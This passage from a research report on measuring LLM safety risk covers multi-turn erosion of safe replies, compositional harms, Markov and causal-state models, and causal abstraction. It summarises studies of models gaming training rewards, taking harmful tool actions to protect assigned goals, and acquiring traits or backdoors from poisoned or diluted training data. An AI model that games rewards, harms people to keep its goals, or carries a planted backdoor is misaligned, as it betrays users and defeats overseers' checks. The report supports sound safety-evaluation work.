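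In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the altered copy to make the event more likely, and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They tested two small models on events whose true probabilities they could check, such as the appearance of certain tokens. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. No one has yet shown the same accuracy for harmful behaviour by a large agent. Yang and colleagues also stress that finding a prompt that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

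### From the first reply to the fifty-first

In all of these calculations, the model retries the same prompt. But in a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next prompt. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tracked conversations for up to 51 replies. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice and about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

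For short conversations, the study generated two versions of every reply and user message, giving 2,048 paths through six replies, and repeated this with ten random seeds. For long ones, it sampled 2,500 single conversations for each model and request. The table gives the share of safe replies at each point.

| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
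| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each figure is the share of replies at a given turn, so the decline isn't just a result of longer conversations having more chances to go wrong. The first-turn labels didn't predict the size of the decline or the order of the models. Four of the six rows start at 100% and end between 22% and 44%. On the medical request, Llama starts ten points above GPT-OSS and ends six points below it.

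A single-turn test could not have predicted this, because it estimates the share of conversations that start in each class but not how often they move between classes. The decline alone doesn't rule out a two-class Markov chain. If all conversations start benign, such a chain drifts towards its long-run mix, and one with a carry-over of 0.77 would match Llama's three medical figures. But its safe share would be almost level by the sixteenth reply, whereas in a run that Salmani and Lewis plot turn by turn, the safe share fell further near the end.

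In the same run, Llama Guard labelled more of the user's messages safe as the conversation went on, while the assistant's replies became less safe, so increasingly explicit requests don't seem to explain the decline in safety. The earlier turns may have influenced the model, but Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone was the cause, because user messages and the assistant's past concessions accumulate together. Their evidence comes from two requests and one automated judge, which may become less reliable on long hostile transcripts. This evidence shows that a large decline can happen, but not how common it is.

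### Benign steps that add up to harm

A late message in such a conversation can look harmless on its own and still ask for something harmful, because it refers back to earlier messages. Outputs that each look harmless can also combine to cause harm. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of an employee who tells a friend about a private matter. The friend lets it slip over dinner, and another guest passes it on to the employee's boss.

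Suppose an AI assistant had drafted these messages and a judge had reviewed them one at a time. The judge could reasonably label all three benign, yet together they revealed something told in confidence to the boss, who could use it against the employee. If any one of the messages had not been sent, the boss would not have found out. Three messages about the weather would have received the same three labels, so no rule that uses only the step labels can recover the label of the whole sequence.

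*Beyond Disclosure* distinguishes compositional harms from risks that accumulate. If an agent uses two badly secured systems, a reviewer of either one can see a problem. In a compositional harm, each step's reviewer is right to find nothing wrong, so judging single steps more accurately would not help.

In an extreme case, two outputs can together reveal a secret that neither reveals anything about alone. Suppose the secret is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One output contains a random bit, and the other reveals only whether that bit equals the secret. Someone who reads either output alone gains zero bits of information about the secret and still has even odds of guessing it, while someone who reads both gains one bit and knows it.

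*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes the point that even if each agent's output reveals little about that agent's own sensitive data, a chain of agents can reveal much more. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) builds test scenarios in which no single agent can see a private fact, but an adversary can work it out by combining several agents' answers. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) concludes that controls on individual steps address this kind of disclosure less than any other kind.

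Labelling every step of a harmful task as harmful isn't a good solution either. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which tries to stop agents before they do damage, points out that such labels would no longer identify when to intervene. It labels a step harmful only if the step carries out an attack or is harmful in itself, and accepts that preparatory steps labelled benign may still be risky. It also tests labels that take later harmful steps into account. Because a step labelled benign can still be part of a harmful task, an evaluator making claims about whole tasks has to label whole tasks.

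### Benign labels on training data

Developers also label text before training a model on it, usually to remove harmful examples. These labels have to predict how the model will behave after training, which depends on more than what a reader can find in the text.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers became fond of owls too, although the numbers had no visible connection to owls. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way. The effect depended on the two models having the same or a closely related starting point, so the same numbers could change one model and leave another almost untouched. A judge who reads only the numbers can't give them one label that is correct for both models.

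The effect of a training example also depends on the rest of the dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with little effect on its own could create a backdoor in small models once they added clean, contrasting data. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. One plausible explanation is that the contrast helps the model learn when to behave differently. Each added example was correctly labelled clean, but adding them still made the result worse. Developers therefore need to train a model on the full mixture and test its behaviour, including under possible triggers, to find out whether a dataset is safe to train on.

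### Reporting what an output did

A defender of the two labels can reply that none of this makes them false. A refusal from Mistral was a refusal, whatever else the model might have written. If an evaluator claims only that a particular output did no harm, the label only has to be correct about that output. That is enough for incident reports and counts of past failures.

Such labels can even support forecasts, if the test contexts closely resemble those in which people will use the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed everything after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The new model was tested on roughly the mix of contexts it would get after release,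 which avoids much of the problem of a benchmark whose mix differs from deployment.

Over three releases, the logarithms of predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. But the rates vary widely between categories, so even a rough method can score well on this measure. For GPT-5.4, reusing the previous model's rates did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful where behaviour had changed. Across the releases, it predicted the direction correctly in 84% of the cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

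The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Because the same graders labelled the simulated and real replies, close agreement between forecast and actual rates is evidence that the labels were consistent, but not that they were correct.

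### Different routes to the same label

An accurate report of a model's behavior can still leave out how that behavior came about. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied this in Qwen2.5-32B. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, in each of which the model could preserve its goal only by doing harm. The model first chose between harm and refusal with a single token, then acted by calling a simulated tool. The researchers also inserted each choice themselves to see what followed choices the model rarely made.

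After a harmful choice, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time. After a refusal, it still took the harmful action about 3% of the time. If w is the probability that the model chooses harm, the total probability of a harmful action is

P(harmful action) = (1 − w) × 0.034 + w × 0.981

The first term covers harmful actions that follow a stated refusal, and the second covers those that follow a harmful choice. With w = 50%, they contribute 1.7 and 49 percentage points. With w = 1%, they contribute 3.4 and 1.0, so most harmful actions would follow a refusal. The 1% calculation is less certain because it applies the 3.4% average to conflicts in which the model strongly prefers to refuse. Many of the inserted refusals came from conflicts where the model would almost always have chosen harm, and those refusals may have been easier to overturn.

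A judge who reads only the stated choice would label the first route benign, while one who checks the tool call would label both routes harmful. The second judge is right about the action, but a developer can't tell from the single label whether to work on the model's choices or on its failure to follow them.

Runs labeled benign can also carry different risks. Jaipersaud and Creager also placed 94 of the conflicts in a simulated mailbox, where the model had to find the relevant facts by reading messages. Only 2.8% of these runs ended in a harmful action, compared with 45.3% when the prompt directly stated the facts and the harmful option. In 84% of the mailbox runs, the model neither refused nor took the harmful action, so the low rate did not come mainly from refusals. Among the 16% that reached either outcome, the harmful share was about 0.028 / 0.16 = 17.5%. If a more capable agent reached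 one of these two outcomes in every run, in the same proportion, its harm rate would be about 17.5%, roughly six times the observed rate.

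## Adding history or context when two classes are not enough

When conversations with the same label carry different risks, the evaluator can add information to the label, such as earlier labels, the type of task or a finer description of the reply. Computational mechanics, a theory of predicting a process from its past, identifies the smallest addition that would be enough.

### Grouping records that give the same forecast

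Consider every possible record of labels so far, and put two records in the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that may follow:

P(all future labels | record 1) = P(all future labels | record 2)

Shalizi and Moore call these groups causal states. Despite the name, they can be found by observing the process without intervening in it.

Two records belong in the same group only if they predict the same whole future, not just the same next label. On both Tuesday and Wednesday, the next label is certain to be "workday", but the weekend is closer on Wednesday. Records of "weekend" and "workday" therefore fall into seven groups, one for each day of the week. The last five labels are always enough to identify the group, and only seven of the 32 possible five-label strings ever occur.

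No grouping coarser than the causal states predicts as well as the full record. If a grouping does predict as well, any two records in the same group must give the same forecast, so each group lies inside a single causal state. The causal states also form a Markov chain, because adding the same new label to two equivalent records produces two records that are also equivalent.

The first invented chain in this report, with its firm refusals, fragile refusals and harmful answers, has these groups if half of all conversations open with each kind of refusal:

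| Labels so far | Chance of harm next |
|---|---|
| One benign reply | 31% |
| Two benign replies, no harm | 19% |
| Three benign replies, no harm | 10% |
| Four benign replies, no harm | 6% |
| A long run of benign replies, no harm | close to 2% |
| Latest reply harmful | 70% |
| Latest reply benign, some earlier reply harmful | 60% |

Three kinds of reply produce infinitely many causal states here, because the chance of harm keeps falling with each benign reply. In practice, the evaluator could merge all records of six or more benign replies, where the chance of harm is below 3%, leaving eight groups.

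Sometimes a simple count can replace the full record of labels. For the conversations with fixed harm rates of 0.1 and 0.9, predicting the next reply requires only the number of harmful labels minus the number of benign ones. The probability that the next reply is harmful is 50% if the difference is zero, 82% if it is one, and 89% if it is two. Ten labels can form 1,024 different records, but the difference takes only 11 values.

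Causal states predict as well as the whole record of labels, but the microstate might predict much better. They also depend on the mix of conversations. If only a quarter of conversations opened with a fragile refusal, the chance of harm after one benign reply would be 16.5% instead of 31%. An evaluator who could tell the two kinds of refusal apart would need only three classes, and their probabilities would be the same for any mix.

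### One variable in place of a long history

Magnets are a physical example. A piece of iron's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields previously applied to it, an effect called hysteresis. A physicist could predict the response from the full history of applied fields. As Shalizi and Moore note, the present field and the iron's present magnetization predict it equally well, because the magnetization already includes the effects of past fields.

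They prove that such a substitute always exists in principle. If the causal states are finer than the observer's classes, at least one additional variable, combined with those classes, identifies the causal states exactly, and usually many variables would work. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can measure one. An evaluator with an open model can read token probabilities at the moment of refusal, but an evaluator who sees only text may have to rely on the record.

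Classes can also be finer than prediction requires. The rod-shaped molecules in a nematic liquid crystal behave the same when turned end to end, so a physicist can ignore which end points up without losing predictive power. Similarly, if two levels of a five-level harm scale always lead to the same forecasts, an evaluator can merge them for forecasting.

### How long a refusal lasts

*Old Habits Die Hard* measures how much a label depends on the one before it. The researchers fitted two-class chains to refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth) and hallucination in three open models. For each model and each of six datasets, they built 100 conversations of 20 turns, with each question similar in topic to the last. They labelled replies by matching strings; for example, a reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", "unable" or "do not".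 When they checked 900 labels by hand, 6.5% were wrong.

The paper reports the trace of each transition table, which is the probability of staying in one class plus the probability of staying in the other. The trace equals 1 plus the carry-over, so it is 1 when the previous label makes no difference. It was close to 1.6 for refusal and 1.1 for hallucination. The next table shows the carry-over instead of the trace. The first two columns of numbers are averages over the three models, and the last is for Llama 3.1 8B alone.

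| Behaviour and dataset | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
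| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Shuffling the questions so that consecutive ones were unrelated removed most of the carry-over. This may be because similar questions produce runs of refusals even if the model ignores its earlier replies, or because those replies influence it more when the topic stays the same.

To separate these explanations, the researchers drew conversations from only 200 questions, so that the same question came up after both labels. The previous label still made a difference, but for refusal the difference was 5 to 17 percentage points, compared with 57 to 59 in the first column. The comparison is inexact because it sets one model against an average of three, but it suggests that refusal persists mostly because of the choice of questions and, to a lesser extent, because of something earlier in the conversation. Someone evaluating refusals could therefore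 gain more by adding the topic to the state than by adding earlier labels.

Labels from two and three turns back also improved the forecast, though much less than the latest one. The researchers found that, at both distances, another refusal was more likely after an unbroken run of refusals than after a run one turn shorter. Labelling errors could explain part of this difference. Suppose the true replies followed an exact two-class chain and string matching mislabelled 6.5% of them at random. If the labels also matched the persistence measured on SORRY-Bench, the chance of a refusal label would be about 91% after two refusal labels and 81% after a non-refusal followed by a refusal, a ten-point gap produced by the errors alone.

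### Agents with five risk levels

Dhodapkar and Pishori defined a state that already includes some history. They recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. After each step, they noted the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five levels: SAFE, MILD, ELEVATED, CRITICAL or VIOLATED. For example, an agent that has read a password file is at ELEVATED, and moves to VIOLATED if it then makes an irreversible network request. The level never went down in the recorded runs.

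Even so, the levels did not form a Markov chain. A statistical test rejected the one-step chain, and forecasts of the next level improved with memory:

| Past levels used | Next level predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.3% |
| 2 | 81.6% |
| 3 | 83.6% |

In the fitted one-step chain, an agent's most likely next level is always its present one. The improvement from longer memory therefore comes from predicting when an agent will move up.

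Part of the missing information was the type of task. Across all tasks, an agent at MILD had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% for an agent at CRITICAL, although CRITICAL is named as the more severe level. Agents reached MILD mostly in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, but reached CRITICAL in tasks of all kinds. As an invented example, suppose 60% of visits to MILD occur in communication tasks, where the five-step risk is 85%, and the rest occur in technical tasks, where it is 2%. The average risk at MILD is then 52%. If 25% of visits to CRITICAL occur in communication tasks, with a risk of 97%, and the rest occur in technical tasks, with a risk of 3%, the average risk at CRITICAL is 27%, even though CRITICAL is riskier than MILD in both kinds of task.

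Fitting a separate chain to each type of task restored the expected order. In communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85.1% from MILD and 96.9% from ELEVATED. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5% from every level. Because the same level implied different risks in different tasks, the evaluator had to know the task to interpret the level.

The model predicts that every agent eventually violates safety because its levels can only rise and it has no state for an agent that has finished its work. In the recorded runs, agents violated safety in 2 of 67 debugging tasks (3%) and 4 of 90 administration tasks (4%). Adding a "finished" state would remove the conflict between the prediction and these runs. If an agent at CRITICAL had a 7% chance of a violation and a 14% chance of finishing at each step, one in three such agents would end in a violation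 and the rest would finish safely.

A chain that fails the test for memory can still be accurate enough for a particular use. Dhodapkar and Pishori used theirs to raise an alarm whenever the forecast risk passed a threshold. On 72 test runs, the chain and a version that used the last two levels both detected 94.7% of violations, with the same share of false alarms. The alarm depends only on which side of the threshold the forecast falls, so a more accurate probability often doesn't change it. The test included only 38 violations, so one more or one fewer detection would have changed the detection rate by 2.6 points. It also took the labels as given. The rules count an email sent after reading sensitive data as a violation even if the agent had removed the sensitive parts, which may have inflated the 100% violation rate in communication tasks.

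### Tasks where a simple chain forecasts well

In some tasks, two classes and one step of memory are enough to forecast an average well. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* describes conversations in which the user asked a multiple-choice question and then repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine more turns. The researchers used 80% of the questions to estimate how often answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. They then forecast accuracy in later turns on the remaining 20%, starting from the first-turn accuracy on those questions. In a second set of experiments, the user also reworded the question each time, and the forecast for the last turn was off by 0.11 points for GPT-4o and 3.99 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

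The chain was much worse at forecasting results for single questions. It closely forecast GPT-4.1-nano's average accuracy in mathematics, but its log loss for individual questions under "Think again" was 0.57. A perfect forecast scores 0, so this was not much better than the 0.69 scored by forecasting 50% for every question.

Another example comes from conversations between two copies of a model. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave the copies opposing points of view on a choice between two options, such as whether a manager should pursue a goal at other people's expense. The copies argued for ten rounds, and each ended every reply with its decision. The label was whether the two decisions matched. All the analysed conversations began in disagreement, so the chain gives the share in agreement after t rounds as

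share in agreement = π (1 − λᵗ)

where π is the long-run share and λ the carry-over. For example, if 30% of disagreeing pairs came to agree in each round and 10% of agreeing pairs fell out again, λ would be 0.6 and π would be 0.75. The share would be 30% after one round, 48% after two and 69% after five.

Across three open models and five datasets, this curve was off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 6.3 for a chain with two steps of memory and 12.2 for a constant. The constant is a weak baseline because every conversation starts with no agreement. This is good evidence that a short memory is enough to predict the average, but an average can hide pairs that never change their positions. For Gemma 4 12B, one of the three models, about 61% of the conversations that began in disagreement also ended in disagreement.

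In both tasks, the question stays the same, the user or the other model applies roughly the same pressure at every turn, and the answer must fall into one of two classes, so the transition probabilities should change little. The researchers also tested each chain on conversations like those that supplied its probabilities, so the mix of cases inside each class stayed about the same. They forecast averages rather than individual conversations. These conditions make forecasting easier, and most of them no longer hold when a persistent user changes the request after each refusal.

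### What each repair costs

More history is the easiest repair to try, because the evaluator already has the labels. It is also the most expensive in data. With k classes and m past turns, there are kᵐ possible records, and each needs its own row of probabilities:

| Classes | 1 past turn | 2 past turns | 3 past turns | 5 past turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 243 |
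| 5 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 3,125 |
| 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 | 777,600,000 |

Estimating a probability near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 visits to a row. Thirty-two rows would therefore need at least 3,200 transitions, and in practice many more, because some records are rare. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of being harmful, three consecutive replies are all harmful once in 8,000 attempts on average.

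Adding history works best when a lasting difference between conversations shows up in the labels, as with the harm rates of 0.1 and 0.9. When the difference lies in the present reply, as with firm and wavering refusals, even the full record of labels would supply almost none of the missing information.

**More classes** would recover all of it in that example, with one additional row, but the judge would have to recognise the new class reliably. GPT-4o recognised Jamil and Schmitt's LEAKY replies much less reliably than the other two kinds, and errors of that size could cancel the benefit of a third class.

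If the type of task is known in advance, **a separate chain for each type** needs far fewer rows than a long history. With five levels, separate chains for four types of task need 20 rows in total, while a chain that uses the last three levels needs 125. Dhodapkar and Pishori needed about 200 runs for their coarse chain over all tasks, and more runs improved its accuracy little. Someone still has to identify the task when making a forecast, and mistaking a communication task for system administration would make the agent look far too safe.

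**A cumulative state** keeps a running maximum or total in place of the full record. With five levels, only 35 of the 125 records of three past levels can occur, because the level never falls. This suits facts that stay true, such as an agent having read a password. It is a poor fit for influences that wear off, because the state is the same whether the agent took a risk two steps ago or forty.

**A continuous score** removes the need for a cutoff between classes. It could be the estimated probability of a harmful reply, or a measurement taken inside the model. The evaluator fits a smooth curve from the score to the chance of harm. The curve needs only a few coefficients, but it can be inaccurate if the risk jumps at some score.

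Internal measurements contain information that the labels omit. When the label changed in the conversations of *Old Habits Die Hard*, the model's internal state turned by only about 77% of the angle between the averages for the two classes, so its state just after a change tended to differ from its state in a settled reply with the same label. Simhi and colleagues found that a model that had just come to agree with its partner remained distinguishable for several turns from one that had agreed all along. But their internal score of agreement was noisy, reversing direction at more than half of the turns in a typical conversation. Neither paper tests whether such a score improves forecasts of the next label, so an evaluator would have to test this before using one.

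In long conversations like those in Salmani and Lewis, evaluators often can't tell which variable to add, because the turn number, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all change together. They could vary these separately, for example by inserting neutral exchanges into some conversations to raise the turn number without adding pressure.

To compare repairs, the evaluator needs to choose one outcome in advance, such as a violation within five steps, and score every repair on conversations not used to fit it. Accuracy at predicting the next class is a poor basis for comparison because the classes differ between repairs. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed data sensitivity from their state, this accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.9%, but the new state no longer distinguished an agent running code on public data from one running it with access to stolen credentials. They kept the less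 predictable version because it described the risk.

### Estimating the risk of whole conversations directly

An evaluator who only needs the chance that a conversation contains any harmful reply can skip the chain. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, define this chance as

P(at least one of the n replies is harmful)

for a conversation drawn at random from a stated distribution. They took 68 scenarios about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons, and prepared 100 user messages for each. The distributions specify how to choose a sequence of these messages, for example by moving between messages with similar meanings. For each scenario and distribution, they sampled 50 sequences, sent them to the model, and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply in the conversation was harmful.

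Each conversation is counted once, as harmful or not, and separate conversations are independent. The number of harmful conversations therefore follows a binomial distribution, and an exact formula gives a 95% interval for the true probability that a conversation is harmful. The replies within a conversation may depend on one another in any way. The paper uses a Markov process only to choose the user's messages and does not assume that the model's labels form a Markov chain.

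The interval's precision depends on how many conversations are sampled, not on how many are possible. One hundred messages can form about nine billion sequences of five different messages, but 50 samples give the same interval as they would for a much smaller set. If none of the 50 conversations contains harm, the interval runs from 0% to 7.1%, and if one does, it runs from 0.1% to 10.6%. The intervals were narrow enough to separate some models. In the cybercrime scenarios, under a distribution that sometimes added a jailbreak prompt, the median interval was 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.

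*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) takes the opposite approach and builds a guarantee for the whole conversation from guarantees for single turns. Multiplying the single-turn guarantees soon gives a weak result, since 95% per turn becomes only 36% over 20 turns. The paper gets a stronger guarantee by dividing conversations into modes and assuming that turns within a mode are almost always safe, so most of the risk comes from changes of mode. It also assumes a rule for how the model's safety margin changes from turn to turn. With these assumptions, the guarantee can cover conversations that nobody has sampled, but it fails if the assumptions are wrong.

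Sampling can also show when harm first occurs. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses the Kaplan–Meier survival curve from medical statistics for conversations of up to ten turns. At each turn, the evaluator takes the conversations still running without a failure and finds the share that get through that turn safely. Multiplying these shares up to a given turn gives the chance of getting past it without a failure. In the medical conversations of Jamil and Schmitt, the result is 0.736 × 0.462 × 0.835 = 28.4%, so 71.6% contained an UNSAFE reply, against 26.4% at the first turn alone. The calculation uses a separate rate for each turn, so it needs no Markov property. If some conversations end early, it assumes that they would have continued like the rest.

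The judge has to be more accurate for conversations than for single replies. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently of one another, would flag 18% of harmless conversations with 20 replies. The estimate also applies only to the length and distribution of conversations that the evaluator sampled. Wang and colleagues' intervals therefore don't put an upper limit on the risk from a user who chooses the worst sequence. Forecasting the risk over 50 turns requires either sampling 50-turn conversations or again making assumptions about how risk develops.

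## Whether changing the label has one definite effect

The repairs so far improve a label's predictions, but even when a label predicts well, changing it may not have a single effect.

In medicine, changing total cholesterol did not have one definite effect on heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments that assigned patients to diets meant to raise or lower the total. Some found that a higher total led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less. The total combines two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. On the account the paper cites, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it.

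Suppose, in a made-up example, that each extra unit of LDL raises a patient's risk of heart disease by 0.1 percentage points and each extra unit of HDL lowers it by the same amount. One diet adds 20 units of LDL and another adds 20 units of HDL. Both diets raise total cholesterol by 20 units, but the first raises the risk by 2 percentage points and the second lowers it by 2. Total cholesterol could still predict heart disease well among people who choose their own diets, if their LDL varies much more than their HDL.

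*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) includes a third component, VLDL, and links total cholesterol to its components by a constraint. Nobody can change the total without changing at least one component, so the instruction "raise total cholesterol" is incomplete without specifying which components to change.

"Make this reply benign" is incomplete in the same way. An evaluator could replace a harmful answer with a refusal, delete a crucial step from it, or swap it for something vague. Suppose the user then asks the model to continue, with these invented results:

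| Present reply | Label | Chance that the next reply is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Complete harmful answer | Harmful | 70% |
| Same answer without the crucial step | Benign | 60% |
| Vague answer | Benign | 35% |
| Firm refusal | Benign | 5% |

Changing the label from harmful to benign lowers the chance of further harm by 10, 35 or 65 points, depending on how the evaluator makes the change.

### Causal abstraction step by step

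Causal abstraction is a condition under which a simple model gives the right answers about interventions on a detailed one. It has five parts:

1. A detailed causal model. In the example, the text of the present reply determines the probabilities of the next reply.
2. A simpler causal model, in which the present label determines the probabilities of the next label.
3. A map τ between their states. Here τ is the judge, which turns each text into a label.
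4. A map ω between their interventions. Inserting a refusal, a vague answer or an incomplete answer corresponds to "set the label to benign".
5. A requirement that the two models agree. For every allowed intervention i,

τ(detailed model after i) = simple model after ω(i)

On the left, the evaluator changes the text, lets the conversation continue and then labels the result. On the right, the evaluator sets the label in the simple model and reads the model's prediction. The resulting label must match the prediction.

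The example fails because the left side is 5%, 35% or 60%, depending on which benign text the evaluator inserts, while the right side has only one number for "set the label to benign". The single number with the smallest maximum error is 32.5%, which is off by 27.5 points for both the refusal and the incomplete answer.

Changing the label has one definite effect if the evaluator allows only two interventions, inserting one fixed refusal or inserting the complete harmful answer. The simple model then needs to make only two predictions, 5% after "set to benign" and 70% after "set to harmful", and both are correct. This restriction is realistic for an output filter that replaces every flagged reply with the same stock refusal.

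The evaluator also has to exclude "do nothing" from the allowed interventions. Suppose 80% of the model's own replies are benign, half of them firm refusals and a quarter each of the other two kinds. Harm then follows 26% of benign replies, so 21% of all conversations contain a benign reply followed by a harmful one. In the simple model, setting a label to the value it already has changes nothing, so setting every label to benign would leave at least those 21% with a harmful next reply. Inserting the fixed refusal everywhere leaves only 5%, and no simple model of these two labels can match both figures. The restricted model correctly predicts what follows the filter's refusals, but not what follows the replies that the filter leaves alone.

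### Exact, stricter and approximate versions

Rubenstein and colleagues call the simple model an exact transformation of the detailed one if the two models agree under every allowed intervention. Every intervention in the simple model must match at least one in the detailed model, and the matching must preserve which interventions extend others. In their example of a room with two light bulbs, removing both bulbs extends the intervention of removing one, so the matching interventions in the simple model must be related in the same way.

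Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that this definition is too permissive. They take two unrelated models, allow no interventions except doing nothing, and give all the probability to one background condition in each. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other. Their first remedy, a uniform transformation, requires the match to hold for every probability distribution over background conditions. For a safety label, this would rule out a match that depends on the benchmark's mix of conversations.

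In a τ-abstraction, the map between states must also determine the map between interventions, and every state of the simple model must correspond to some detailed state. Suppose an evaluator changes only the customer's name in a reply. The new name is compatible with both a harmful and a benign text, so the change corresponds to doing nothing in the simple model and must therefore leave every label as it was.

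Beckers and Halpern give a physical example in which this requirement fails. The detailed model contains an object's mass, velocity and height, and the simple one contains its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass still allows any combination of energies, so it corresponds to doing nothing in the simple model, even though doubling the mass doubles both energies. The abstraction works if every allowed intervention sets mass, velocity and height together.

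A strong abstraction must support every intervention in the simple model. In a constructive abstraction, each simple variable also summarizes a separate group of detailed variables. Labels on successive replies have this structure, because each label summarizes one reply. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice, but they keep the weaker versions for cases with restricted interventions. In one such case, 99 voters belong to three groups whose members respond alike to two advertisements. The group totals are a good summary for someone choosing which advertisements to run, but they don't specify what changing voter 3's vote alone would correspond to.

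Because exact agreement is rare in science, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends the theory to simple models that are only roughly right, such as the ideal gas law. Its main example is El Niño, a pattern of warm water in the Pacific. An earlier study had reduced detailed maps of wind and sea temperature to a few classes of each. It required that changing the wind class have a well-defined effect on the temperature class, no matter which detailed wind pattern produced the new class. The resulting model was informative, but its predictions were approximate.

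Whether an approximate label is accurate enough can depend on how error is measured. Suppose 90% of the edits in the earlier example insert a firm refusal, 5% a vague answer and 5% an incomplete one. A model that predicts 5% harm after every edit is wrong by 4.25 percentage points on average, but by 55 points for an incomplete answer. The average error may be a good enough measure for a developer who controls the edits, but not for a claim about adversaries.

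### Predictive classes and causal classes

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) compares two ways of grouping images, one for predicting a behaviour and one for intervening on it. Two images belong to the same predictive class if the behaviour is equally likely when either occurs naturally. They belong to the same causal class if the behaviour is equally likely after someone inserts either image without changing anything else. The two groupings can differ, just as a barometer reading predicts the weather even though moving the needle doesn't change the weather.

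In their main example, a hidden coin toss puts a vertical bar in an image and also makes the behaviour more likely. A second coin toss adds a horizontal bar, which influences the behaviour through the image itself. With invented numbers, let the behaviour have a 10% chance to begin with, plus 30 points if the first coin came up heads and 40 points if the image has a horizontal bar:

| Image | Chance when the image occurs naturally | Chance after someone inserts the image |
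|---|---|---|
| No bars | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical bar only | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal bar only | 50% | 65% |
| Both bars | 80% | 65% |

The images fall into four predictive classes but only two causal ones, because painting a vertical bar into an image doesn't affect the coin and so doesn't change the behaviour.

Chalupka and colleagues' Causal Coarsening Theorem states that this pattern holds in almost all cases, with each causal class consisting of one or more whole predictive classes. Exceptions require a numerical coincidence. For example, if both influences added 40 points, an image with only a vertical bar and one with only a horizontal bar would both predict a 50% probability of the behaviour, but inserting them would give 30% and 70%. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) generalises the theorem to classes of effects as well as causes, and *Causal Feature Learning in the Social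 Sciences* (2025) extends it to continuous variables by dividing them into bins.

The theorem usually doesn't support the harmful–benign label. It allows causal classes to be coarse, but it starts from classes whose members all lead to the same forecast, and "benign" usually isn't such a class. The theorem does let an evaluator run a smaller experiment. They can group replies by what tends to follow them, insert one example from each group into conversations, and then merge the groups whose examples have the same effect. Suppose harm follows vague answers more often than it follows refusals, but only because persistent users tend to receive vague answers. Inserting either reply for the same users would then have the same effect, so the evaluator could merge the two groups.

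### How this condition differs from lumpability

Lumpability is a condition on how a chain moves without intervention, while causal abstraction concerns the results of interventions, which can produce texts that the model would never write.

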